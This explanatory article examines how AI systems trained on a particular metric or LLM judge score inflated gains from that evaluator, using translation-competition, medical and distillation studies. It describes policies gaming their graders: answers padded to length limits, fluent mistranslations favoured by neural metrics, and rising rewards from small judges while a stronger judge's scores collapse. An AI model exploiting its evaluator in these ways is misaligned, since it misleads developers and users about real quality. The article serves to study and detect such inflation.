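# Home-field advantage: AI systems graded by the evaluator that trained them

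## What home-field advantage is and how it is measured

AI developers often use the same grader's scores to train a system and to measure how much it has improved. Home-field advantage is the part of that measured improvement that an unrelated check on quality does not confirm. The pattern was visible by 2016 in image captioning, where researchers trained systems on formulas that compare a caption's words with those in human-written captions. It affects more fields now that language models grade one another's work in medicine, search and safety.

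A case from the job site LinkedIn shows the basic pattern. In *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to read a member's profile and write a short job-search query. During training, a second model, Qwen3-8B, scored each query against written criteria, and the training process made high-scoring queries more likely. On profiles kept out of training, the best version improved by 0.265 on a scale from −1 to +1 when Qwen3-8B graded the queries. That was 2.4 times the gain of 0.111 measured with Llama-3.3-70B, a model from another company that had no part in the training.

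Part of that gap has causes other than home-field advantage. Llama-3.3-70B used a longer list of criteria than Qwen3-8B, scored 1,000 profiles rather than about 50,000, and rated the starting model much higher. The LinkedIn team did not try to separate these causes.

The training evaluator is the metric, judge model or group of raters whose scores shaped the system. An independent reference is a measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to the training evaluator's, such as an exact answer key, a test that runs the submitted code, or expert raters. Home-field advantage is the gain measured by the training evaluator minus the gain measured by the independent reference. Llama-3.3-70B is a held-out judge, meaning it played no part in training, but it does not quite qualify as an independent reference because nobody has shown that its errors are unrelated to those of Qwen3-8B.

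### How an evaluator shapes a system

The oldest automatic evaluators are formulas. BLEU, a translation metric, scores a text by the word sequences it shares with a human translation. Many later metrics are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. A reward model similarly learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its score is used to train another model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models are similar enough to share the same faults, although the researchers who build them seldom cite each other. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a question, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a score or a preference. The instructions often include a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet.

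All of these stand in for human judgement, and all are exposed to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. The aiming can happen in several ways:

- In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes several answers to a prompt, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring answers more likely.
- In data filtering, the evaluator picks the examples from which the system will learn.
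- In distillation, a larger model writes the training examples, and that model or a close relative later grades the result.
- In best-of-several selection, training is already over. The system produces a pool of candidate outputs and the evaluator chooses the one to submit.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls all these routes "metric interference". It classes selection among finished outputs as direct interference and the routes that pass through a model's weights as indirect. In its translation experiments, direct interference distorted scores more. One project can combine several routes. For *ActReview* (2026), a system that writes peer reviews of scientific papers, GPT-5.4 enriched the training data, built the rubrics, scored the rewards and compared the final outputs.

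The choice of evaluator affects the trained system. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on the same medical questions and rubrics, changing only the judge. Across five judges, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The spread between judges was about as large as the smallest gain from training. The models' habits also differed by judge. After training with gpt-oss-120b as judge, 97% of answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with about 4% before.

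### Real gain, luck and bias

A rising score can mix real improvement with two kinds of error. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, who also survey the evidence behind 114 studies of self-improving systems, separate them with a simple additive model. Let *u* be the true quality of a system. The score that guides development is then

development score = *u* + *b* + noise

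where *b* is systematic bias: whatever the evaluator overrates again and again, such as length or a plausible tone. The noise is the luck of a particular set of test questions. A second grader, brought in to check the result, gives

audit score = *u* + λ*b* + fresh noise

The coefficient λ (lambda) measures how much of the first evaluator's bias, *b*, the second one shares. It is 0 for a grader whose errors are unrelated to *b*, and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. A judge that overrates a system equally before and after training still gives the right difference, so only changes in *b* affect a measured gain. If the fresh noise averages out to zero, the audited gain exceeds the true gain by λ times the change in *b*.

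If training raises true quality by 2 points and bias by 3, and there is no noise, the training evaluator measures a gain of 5 points. A second judge that shares half the bias (λ = 0.5) measures 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, and an independent reference measures 2. The home-field advantage is therefore 5 − 2 = 3 points, but comparing the training evaluator with the second judge shows only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 points of it.

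A developer who had only the two judges would see a gap of 1.5 and could not tell how much bias remained in the 3.5. Small gaps are even harder to interpret. A gap of 0.3 could mean that bias rose by 0.3 and the second judge shares none of it, or that bias rose by 3 and the second judge shares nine-tenths of it. Estimating λ requires a reference, because λ is the second judge's excess over the reference (1.5) divided by the training evaluator's excess (3). Knowing who made a judge is not enough to tell how much bias it shares. Chen and colleagues point out that models from different families can have a bias in common, and that the same model may show less of it under a different prompt.

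Noise also inflates scores in another way, which the same paper isolates with a "null loop". A developer scores a starting system on a fixed set of tasks, then tries 99 modifications in turn and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. None of the modifications helps, so the scores differ only by chance. The first has a one-in-two chance of setting a new record, the second one in three, and the last one in a hundred. These chances add up to about 4.2, which is the expected number of accepted modifications. If the noise follows a bell curve, the final record is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting score. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about 5 points of apparent progress.

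The calculation assumes that each version's luck is independent. Real modifications resemble one another and tend to succeed on the same questions, and if their errors were perfectly correlated, the loop would accept none of them. The figure is therefore a reference point, not a forecast. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the size of the effect with a test in which two systems had identical true performance. Reporting the best of 3 attempts on the same data used to pick the winner inflated the score by 1.5 percentage points, and the best of 50 by 4.0.

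In practice, luck often matters less than this. *Scientist World* (2026) had AI agents improve published research methods, let them optimise one metric during the run, and then scored them on data they had never seen. A gain reversed on the unseen data in 8% of the runs that improved an existing method and 5% of those that designed a new one. Counting only reversals misses smaller losses, though, since a gain can shrink by half without reversing.

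Luck and bias need different remedies. Testing on held-out tasks, which nobody used for training or for choosing between versions, removes the luck, because a version that was lucky on one set of questions is no more likely than any other to be lucky on the next. It doesn't remove bias, since a judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new questions too. To reduce bias, the developer has to change the judge, and a new judge helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the old one's.

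| Part of the reported gain | New tasks, same judge | New tasks, held-out judge | New tasks, independent reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | remains | remains | remains |
| Lucky selection | disappears | disappears | disappears |
| Added bias | remains in full | remains in proportion to λ | disappears |

On held-out tasks, home-field advantage is the bias term alone. In the LinkedIn comparison, both graders scored held-out profiles from countries outside the training data, so lucky selection can explain little of the difference between the graders.

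### Reading a cross-evaluation table

The standard way to look for the effect is to train several systems, each on a different evaluator, and score every system on all the evaluators. In an early example, *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) trained four captioning models, each on a different metric. Each cell in the table gives the change from the model's score before this training. The diagonal, in bold, shows the change on the metric each model was trained on.

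| Trained on | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | **+15.4** | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | **+4.6** | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | **+3.1** | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | **+1.8** |

In each column, the largest gain belongs to the model trained on that column's metric. This alone proves little, since a model trained for some quality may really have more of it. Some designs also guarantee this result. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) note in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that when a metric that needs no reference text picks the best of several translations, its pick scores highest on that metric by definition.

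The off-diagonal cells are more informative. Training on METEOR raised METEOR by 1.8 points but lowered the other three metrics below their starting values, CIDEr by more than 10 points. Training on CIDEr raised all four metrics. It raised BLEU by 3.3 points, compared with 4.6 from training on BLEU itself, so the CIDEr gain looks largely real. But all four metrics compare a caption's wording with human captions, so they may all be wrong in the same way. A cross-evaluation table made up only of related evaluators can show that home-field advantage exists, but measuring its size requires a column for an independent reference.

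Numbers from different columns can't simply be subtracted, because they may be on different scales. A rise of 15.4 in CIDEr and one of 1.8 in METEOR, for example, are in different units. Two judges that both score from −1 to +1 can have the same problem, because one may be lenient and give mostly scores near the top. The additive model requires a common scale or a linear conversion between scales, so it is not enough for the evaluators to rank systems in the same order.

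In the LinkedIn results, Qwen3-8B gave the starting model 0.282 and Llama-3.3-70B gave it 0.595, so the second judge's scores had far less room to rise. If both scales end at +1, the trained model closed about 37% of the remaining distance by the first judge's scores and 27% by the second's, which lowers the inflation factor from 2.4 to about 1.35. Neither factor is the correct one, because the data do not determine how the two scales correspond. Differences in scale are a weaker explanation when the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. For a version trained without a rule against copying phrases from the profile, Qwen3-8B's scores rose by 0.092 and Llama-3.3-70B's fell by 0.036. No linear conversion between the scales turns a gain into a loss, although the loss only just exceeds the team's margin of error of 0.03, and the longer list of criteria may account for part of it.

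Comparing how much each model's score changes between evaluators avoids much of the scale problem. In the HealthBench experiments, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge scored 33.89 under one evaluator and 30.80 under another, a drop of 3.09 points. The model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 33.81 and 33.15, a drop of 0.66. If the second evaluator were merely stricter, it should have lowered both scores by about the same amount, since they started almost level. The difference between the drops, about 2.4 points, is a fair estimate of how much more the first evaluator favoured the GPT-4o-mini-trained model, provided the second evaluator does not favour either model.

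Every evaluator also needs to score the starting model, because comparing only the trained model's scores can hide a difference in the measured gain. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the judge used in training and an outside judge both gave the trained model 0.795. The training judge had given the starting model 0.756, while the outside judge gave it 0.772, so the gain was 0.039 by the first judge's scores and 0.023 by the second's. The experiment used only 81 prompts and generated new answers for the outside judge, and *Autorubric* warns that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the judge.

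### Two neighbouring problems

Test-set contamination occurs when the training data includes test questions or close copies of them. Because the problem is in the questions, developers can look for it by comparing them with the training data. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) removed every training instruction that closely matched a question in any of three benchmarks, retrained the model, and found that its advantage did not come from the overlap. Such a filter would not remove home-field advantage, which doesn't depend on leaked questions and appears just as readily on new ones.

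The other related concept is self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text that it wrote. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure it against objective checks. They count how often a judge wrongly passes an answer on checks that the answer fails, then divide the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. The division corrects for general leniency, and the objective checks exclude cases in which the judge's own answer was better. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

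Home-field advantage comes from training a system on a judge's scores, so it differs from self-preference, which is a judge's bias toward text it wrote. A policy can learn to exploit a judge that has no self-preference, for instance by writing longer answers. A judge's fixed preference for its own model family raises scores equally before and after training, so it doesn't affect the gain. The two effects overlap when training makes a system write more like its judge, which is a particular risk in distillation.

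### The objection that the gain is real

A sceptic can fairly reply that evaluators are useful because they track quality, and that a system which scores better on its training evaluator has usually improved. Several results support this. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) reports a 4-billion-parameter medical model that served as its own judge during training. Its score under a separate, fixed grader still rose from 7.22 to 13.64, though training the same model with stronger judges raised it to as much as 17.89. In *ARBOR* (2026), which trains search agents, the outside judge graded every method slightly more strictly, but the gains over the standard training method stayed almost the same, at 1.9 to 4.0 points.

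Both checks rely on a second language model, so they cannot exclude errors that the two judges share. *ActReview* uses both human annotators and an outside judge on the same 200 test cases. Win rates from GPT-5.4, the training evaluator, differed from the human win rates by 1.81 points on average, and those from Claude, the outside judge, by 1.88. These results show no sign that taking part in training made GPT-5.4 less accurate. However, the averages ignore the direction of the errors, so one judge could consistently favour the trained system while the other errs in both directions.

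A developer cannot assume that a system's score is inflated simply because the training evaluator and the final grader are the same model. The advantage can be close to zero, but it can also account for the whole gain. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies kept earning higher rewards from small judges while a stronger judge's scores for them collapsed. The size of the advantage can also change within a single training run, so an estimate from an early version of a system does not carry over to a later one.

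## Machine translation systems tuned to quality metrics

Machine translation offers unusually good evidence on home-field advantage because the field collects many human ratings. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which professional translators and other bilingual annotators rate the entries. Many teams tune their entries with the same automatic metrics that researchers use for evaluation, and the human ratings can serve as an independent check.

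Most of the evidence concerns four metrics and their variants:

- COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings. It reads the source text, the translation and a human reference translation. XCOMET is a later relative, and CometKiwi is a version that needs no reference.
- MetricX is Google's neural metric. It predicts how bad the errors are, so a lower score is better. MetricX-QE works without a reference.
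- BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with a reference and ignores the source.
- chrF is a formula that counts the character sequences a translation shares with a reference.

### How a metric chooses a translation

In greedy decoding, a translation model writes a sentence by taking the most probable next word at every step. This produces a single translation and uses no metric. Two other methods apply a metric after the model has written several candidates.

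Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for the candidate that best matches all the others:

1. The model writes *n* translations of the same sentence, choosing words partly at random so that the candidates differ.
2. Each candidate also serves as a pseudo-reference, a stand-in for the human translation that the metric would normally need.
3. The metric scores every candidate against every pseudo-reference.
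4. The system submits the candidate with the highest average score.

For candidates *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and a metric *M*, the method picks the *y*ᵢ that maximises

(1/*n*) Σⱼ *M*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Suppose the metric scores the matches among three candidates at 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.7 for B and C. Leaving out each candidate's match with itself, the averages are 0.70 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.65 for C, so B wins because it is the most typical of the three. A mistake that most candidates share can therefore help a candidate win, especially when the metric doesn't use the source sentence.

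Quality-estimation (QE) reranking is simpler than MBR decoding. It scores each candidate against the source with a metric that needs no reference, then picks the candidate with the highest score. With 128 candidates, it takes 128 calls to the metric, while MBR decoding takes 128 × 128, or about 16,000.

Both methods leave the translation model unchanged. Data filtering uses the metric earlier, to select the highest-scoring of millions of sentence pairs as training material. In all three cases, the metric is the training evaluator.

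### Single metrics and ensembles under human evaluation

In 2024 it was common to choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another, on the assumption that the second was neutral. Kovacs and colleagues, at Google, tested this. They had the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations per sentence in 14 language pairs, then applied MBR decoding or QE reranking with 17 different metrics. The table gives average scores for five of the metrics, with each metric's score for its own choices in bold.

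| Translation chosen by | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 85.0 | 76.6 | 50.4 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | **87.4** | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 83.8 | 85.5 | **82.3** | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 77.8 | **58.6** |

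As in the captioning experiment, the best score in every column is on the diagonal. But choosing with MetricX also raised the XCOMET-XXL score from 82.3 to 85.5. A developer using XCOMET-XXL as the outside check would have reported a clear improvement. For the same translations, chrF fell by almost 7 points, and COMET22 and BLEURT fell slightly. Automatic scores alone can't show which metric is right, because chrF also penalises good translations that are worded differently from the reference.

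Human raters then annotated translations in six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. For each pair, they marked the type and severity of every error in translations of 400 source passages, using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme. The same rater handled all translations of a given passage, so a strict rater could not put one system at a disadvantage.

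The raters generally did not find translations chosen by a single metric better than greedy ones, and in four cases they found them significantly worse. One of these cases was MetricX decoding from Chinese into English, where other neural metrics had shown a significant improvement. Overall, the raters also rated MetricX-QE's choices lower than greedy translations, although six other neural metrics, including three versions of CometKiwi, scored them higher. For these systems the entire gain was home-field advantage, and the held-out neural metrics shared too much of the bias to reveal this.

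One Chinese sentence from the test set shows what went wrong. In it, a seller replies about a parcel, saying not yet, but it can ship in the afternoon. The greedy translation had a small fluency flaw. Selection with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL produced a smoother version in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock, which the source does not mention. The human rater assigned this version 10 error points for accuracy. MetricX gave it an error score of 0.259, compared with 0.659 for the greedy translation.

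The averages show the same trade of accuracy for fluency. On Chinese user reviews, MetricX decoding cut the fluency error score from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the accuracy error score from 1.23 to 2.36. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the decoding method is partly responsible. MetricX compares candidates with one another without using the source text, so a fluent invention that appears in many of the 128 candidates looks well supported.

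Combining metrics worked better. The most successful ensemble mixed neural metrics with formulas such as chrF. Each metric ranked the 128 candidates, and the system submitted the one with the best average rank. Raters judged the ensemble's translations significantly better than greedy ones overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. This is probably because the metrics make different mistakes. CometKiwi and COMET22 both gave the out-of-stock translation lower scores than the greedy one, and the ensemble chose a version that was accurate but slightly clumsy. An ensemble does not protect against mistakes that all its metrics share.

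These findings conflict with earlier human evaluations. Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that raters preferred MBR translations to greedy ones, even when the MBR translations were chosen using a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the quality of the greedy translations. Older systems wrote awkward sentences, so selecting translations with a metric that rewards fluency corrected real faults. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters scored them above the professional reference translations in all six language pairs. Because there was little fluency left to gain, the loss of accuracy outweighed it. The team also considered whether the metrics were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text, but found no clear effect of text type.

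That explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody has repeated the experiment with an older translation system and the same raters. The study also used only one translation model and one rater per translation. Tuning to a single metric can still improve translations. A 2025 abstract in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* describes Direct Quality Optimization, which trains a multilingual model on the preferences of a quality-estimation metric, and reports that human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

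### Filtering data distorts scores less than choosing outputs

MBR decoding puts a metric under heavy pressure, because the system searches many candidates for the one that the metric overrates. Filtering training data is a weaker form of what Pombal and colleagues call metric interference. To measure it, they trained the small language model Gemma-2B on four sets of 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One set was random, and CometKiwi, MetricX-QE and XCOMET each selected another. The sets hardly overlapped, so the metrics must have favoured different features. These are the results for English into Chinese:

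| Training data selected by | CometKiwi | MetricX-QE (lower is better) | XCOMET | BLEURT | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 3.93 | 69.47 | 59.71 | 24.36 | 21.70 |
| CometKiwi | **72.99** | 2.59 | 73.23 | 62.73 | 26.57 | 26.16 |
| MetricX-QE | 72.08 | **2.44** | 73.81 | 61.87 | 24.04 | 23.07 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 3.30 | **74.75** | 59.05 | 26.13 | 24.16 |

CometKiwi and MetricX-QE each score the model trained on their own data selection higher than the other, so at least one of the two rankings must be wrong. But the gap between the models is small compared with their gains over random data. By CometKiwi's scores, its own selection raised quality by 5.20 points and MetricX-QE's raised it by 4.29, a difference of about a sixth of the larger gain. By MetricX-QE's scores, its own selection raised quality by 1.49 points and CometKiwi's by 1.34, a difference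 of about a tenth of the larger gain.

If the two models are equally good and neither metric favours the other's selection, those differences are the home-field advantage. The second condition is doubtful because neural metrics learn from similar data and may share biases. BLEU and chrF provide a partial check because they are formulas. Selection by CometKiwi raised BLEU by 4.5 points and chrF by 2.2, which a bias confined to neural metrics wouldn't explain. Most of that model's gain is therefore probably real, although the experiment included no human ratings.

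The evidence for filtering with XCOMET is weaker. The resulting model improved by 5.28 points on XCOMET, about as much as CometKiwi's model improved on CometKiwi. But it improved by only 0.75 points on CometKiwi and declined slightly on BLEURT. The size of the home-field advantage from filtering evidently depends on the metric.

The metrics diverged much more under MBR decoding in the same language pair. Pombal and colleagues generated 20 candidate translations per sentence with Tower-v2-7B, a language model specialised for translation. When they used COMET to choose among the candidates, the COMET score rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21 and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. In ordinary comparisons, a lead of more than one COMET point means that people would prefer the leading system more than 90% of the time, but this rule of thumb fails when COMET has been used to choose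 the translations.

The damage comes from a minority of sentences. When the researchers moved from the 7-billion- to the 70-billion-parameter model, an improvement that involved no metric, COMET and chrF changed in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. Under COMET decoding, that share fell to about 63%, and COMET rose while chrF fell for roughly a third of sentences. A sentence whose chrF score did not change gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Choosing translations with BLEURT distorted COMET scores similarly but less, which is another reason not to use one neural metric to check another.

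LLM judges followed the same pattern. Using Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, to choose Chinese-to-English translations raised their average Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET score from 81.58 to 80.78.

### Correcting the score instead of the system

Human ratings are expensive, so Pombal and colleagues looked for a way to repair the inflated scores. Their method, MINTADJUST, predicts what score a translation would have received from the metric if the metric had played no part in choosing it. With COMET as the interfering metric, it works as follows:

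1. Collect translations from a system that didn't use COMET, such as the greedy output of the same model.
2. Score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a statistical model, here a random forest of 1,000 shallow decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Score the tuned system's translations with those four metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

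Suppose a tuned translation scores 90 on COMET, but its other four scores resemble those of ordinary translations that score 87 on COMET. MINTADJUST would lower its score to about 87. The method needs no human ratings.

The team tested it on data from the 2024 WMT competition, where one entry, a version of Tower-v2, had used COMET for MBR decoding. That entry came first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The team compared it with each of its rivals and measured soft pairwise accuracy, which is 1 when a metric ranks two systems in the same order as the human ratings and with the same statistical confidence.

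MINTADJUST scored 0.8278 over all rivals, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET. The correction helped a little more among the strongest rivals (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), raising the score from 0.6775 to 0.6846. Replacing COMET with MetricX or XCOMET, which were not used to choose the translations, slightly lowered accuracy in both comparisons.

Other versions of MINTADJUST did better. The best used only reference-based metrics, was trained on the translations of all the other systems, and reached 0.8656. It was the best of 18 versions tried on the same data, so some of its lead may be luck. Averaging the same metrics' scaled scores for each sentence reached 0.8457.

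The correction is also limited to the part of COMET's bias that the other metrics don't share. If all five overrate a fluent mistranslation, the predicted score will be too high as well. Using only formulas such as chrF as inputs would reduce the shared bias, but accuracy then fell to about 0.61 because those formulas capture too little about quality. A user also has to know which metric the system was tuned to, and teams don't always disclose that. The evaluation covered only one tuned system and one interfering metric.

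### The 2025 competition

WMT's 2025 competition repeated the Tower-v2 story with a different system and a broader set of metrics. The organisers first built an automatic ranking called AutoRank, described by Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*. For most language pairs it combined five scores:

- two LLM judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, both using a grading prompt called GEMBA and no reference
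- XCOMET-XL and MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, neural metrics that use a reference
- CometKiwi-XL, a neural metric that doesn't

The organisers put the five metrics on a common scale, averaged them with equal weight and rescaled the result so that the best system received 1. They used only chrF++, a variant of chrF, for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because the other metrics are unproven in those languages. They warned at the time that some teams had optimised for the metrics used in the ranking, and that combining several metrics would not fully solve this problem because learned metrics tend to agree with one another.

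Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system built on Tencent's Hunyuan model, ranked first on automatic metrics in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. In the human evaluation, the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which placed in the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). The organisers describe Shy-hunyuan-MT's human results as considerably lower than those of the top-rated systems.

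A range of ranks in the table means that the annotators' scores did not clearly separate the systems in that range. The ranking also includes human translations. Scores run from 0 to 100 except for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, where they are error penalties and zero is perfect.

| Language pair | Human rank of Shy-hunyuan-MT | Its human score | Best other machine system |
|---|---|---|---|
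| English to Korean | 1–3 | −2.5 | −2.7 |
| English to Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English to Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2–3 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| English to Chinese | 2–4 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| English to Serbian | 2–4 | 92.2 | 94.2 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 3–7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| English to Ukrainian | 4–5 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| Czech to German | 4–7 | 87.2 | 90.7 |
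| English to Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English to Maasai | 6 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| English to Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 19 | 1.7 | 94.9 |

The size of the fall varies a great deal. The system was strong, but the metrics made it look like the strongest. In eight of the 14 pairs scored from 0 to 100, it finished within 4 points of its best machine rival. In ten of all 16 pairs, it was the best of the small, openly released systems, which competed in a separate category.

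Kocmi and colleagues suggest that the system's training may explain the discrepancy. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the system for high scores from XCOMET-XXL and from a GEMBA judge running on DeepSeek V3. Three of AutoRank's five components were closely related to these evaluators, although neither evaluator was itself included. The three were the smaller XCOMET-XL and GEMBA running on two other models.

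The English-to-Czech scores are only partly consistent with that account. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 0.639 on XCOMET-XL, well above Gemini's 0.574, and it also led on MetricX and CometKiwi. Both LLM judges and the human annotators rated Gemini higher, though one judge did so by only 0.1 points. In this language pair, the distortion appeared in the neural metrics. The GEMBA reward, which came from a different underlying model, did not give the system a lead with either judge.

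Some of the misplacements have little to do with tuning. The annotators gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 points for Egyptian Arabic, and according to the findings, systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Quality-estimation metrics usually receive no information about the target language, so they can't penalise this. The GPT-4.1 judge's prompt did specify the target language, but the judge still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0, only 9 points below the 84.1 it gave GPT-4.1's own translations. The annotators' scores for the two systems were 74 points apart. In Maasai, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on chrF++, which is not listed in the findings as one of its training signals. This suggests that chrF++ is a poor metric for Maasai, a language in which the annotators gave even the human translation less than 10 points.

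Nobody can calculate Shy-hunyuan-MT's home-field advantage exactly, because the competition did not include the same model before its metric training. Cohere's Command A comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. The organisers ran the standard model, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, a version with preference training and MBR decoding. Annotators rated both in eight language pairs. AutoRank placed the tuned version higher in all eight. The annotators scored it higher in six, and clearly higher in three of those: English to Czech, English to Ukrainian and Czech to Ukrainian.

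In the other two pairs, tuning coincided with a lower human score. For Czech to German, AutoRank improved from 4.8 to 2.1 while the human score fell from 86.8 to 85.6. For Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank improved from 8.6 to 4.1 while the human score fell from 74.0 to 34.6. The comparison is only approximate, because the two versions differ in more than their use of metrics and the organisers gave the standard model a generic prompt. It suggests that tuning often helps, but that AutoRank didn't show when tuning did harm.

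Human ratings have errors too. On a set of passages that every annotator scored, the average correlation between two annotators was only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese, so small differences in rank for those language pairs mean little. But these errors have no evident connection with XCOMET's, so human ratings can still serve as an independent reference.

### From neural metrics to LLM judges

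By 2026, several translation teams had stopped relying on the older neural metrics. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various evaluators could reproduce the human ranking of eight translations of the same passage, using texts from the 2025 competition. On a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 a perfect match, the best neural metric reached 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian, while the best LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that XCOMET and MetricX no longer track human evaluation well, and uses GPT-5.6 Sol as its judge instead.

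WMT26 included a separate contest for evaluation methods. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *Hy-MT3* (2026) reproduces results from it for eight translation directions. System-level agreement with human ratings, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, was 0.924 for a judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash. Among the older metrics, chrF reached 0.890, COMET22 0.862 and XCOMET-XXL 0.822. chrF, a simple formula, did better than the two neural metrics, although a year earlier the organisers had described chrF++ as a surface metric that repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement.

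Metric interference could explain the reversal. Teams often tune their systems with COMET and related metrics but seldom with chrF, so chrF may have lost less of its accuracy. Text length could also explain it, because the neural metrics did well on single sentences and the competition now uses whole paragraphs. The published figures can't separate the two explanations. A direct test would compare each metric's accuracy on tuned and untuned systems within the same competition.

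LLM judges are better evaluators for now, but teams have begun to tune with them too. The University of Amsterdam's 2026 entry, described by Wu and colleagues, had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each write eight candidate translations of every passage. Gemini 3.5 Flash also served as the judge, comparing candidates in pairs, in both orders, and the system submitted the one with the best record. Evaluating this entry with Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best official judge in the WMT26 contest, would mean relying on a model closely related to the one that chose its outputs.

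Tencent's own evaluation hints at the same problem. *Hy-MT3* scores systems with TransRubric, which averages the marks of two LLM judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Translations that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote with extended reasoning rank first, with a score of 94.09. When scored by GEMBA running on GPT-OSS-120B, they rank fourth, behind those of Claude, GPT-6.1 and Kimi. This looks like self-preference, although the two methods also use different grading instructions.

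In the table, the score of Tencent's largest Hy-MT model on translations between Chinese and 32 other languages rose by 3.64 points from one generation to the next under TransRubric, but by only 0.32 under GEMBA. This difference is not by itself a sign of home-field advantage, because TransRubric seems to spread good systems further apart whoever made them. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which Tencent did not build, leads the older Hy-MT model by 2.53 points under TransRubric and 0.39 under GEMBA.

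The competition's organisers have responded by reducing the role of automatic scores. In this year's rules, WMT (2026) promised human evaluation of every entry except obviously broken ones, and no preliminary automatic ranking. In 2025, AutoRank determined which systems the annotators evaluated, usually 18 per language pair. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take the place of one that was not, and the excluded system's automatic rank then became its official result.

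## Student models trained on the judge's own writing

A translation metric shapes a system by selecting its outputs or training data. In distillation, a teacher model writes the training data, as answers for a smaller student model to imitate. Here the teacher is the future judge or a closely related model. The judge gives no scores during training, but the student learns to write in the judge's style. If the judge overrates that style, the student's score rises. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

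### Two teachers judge each other's students

The main experiment used three models as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B. It had four steps:

1. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts.
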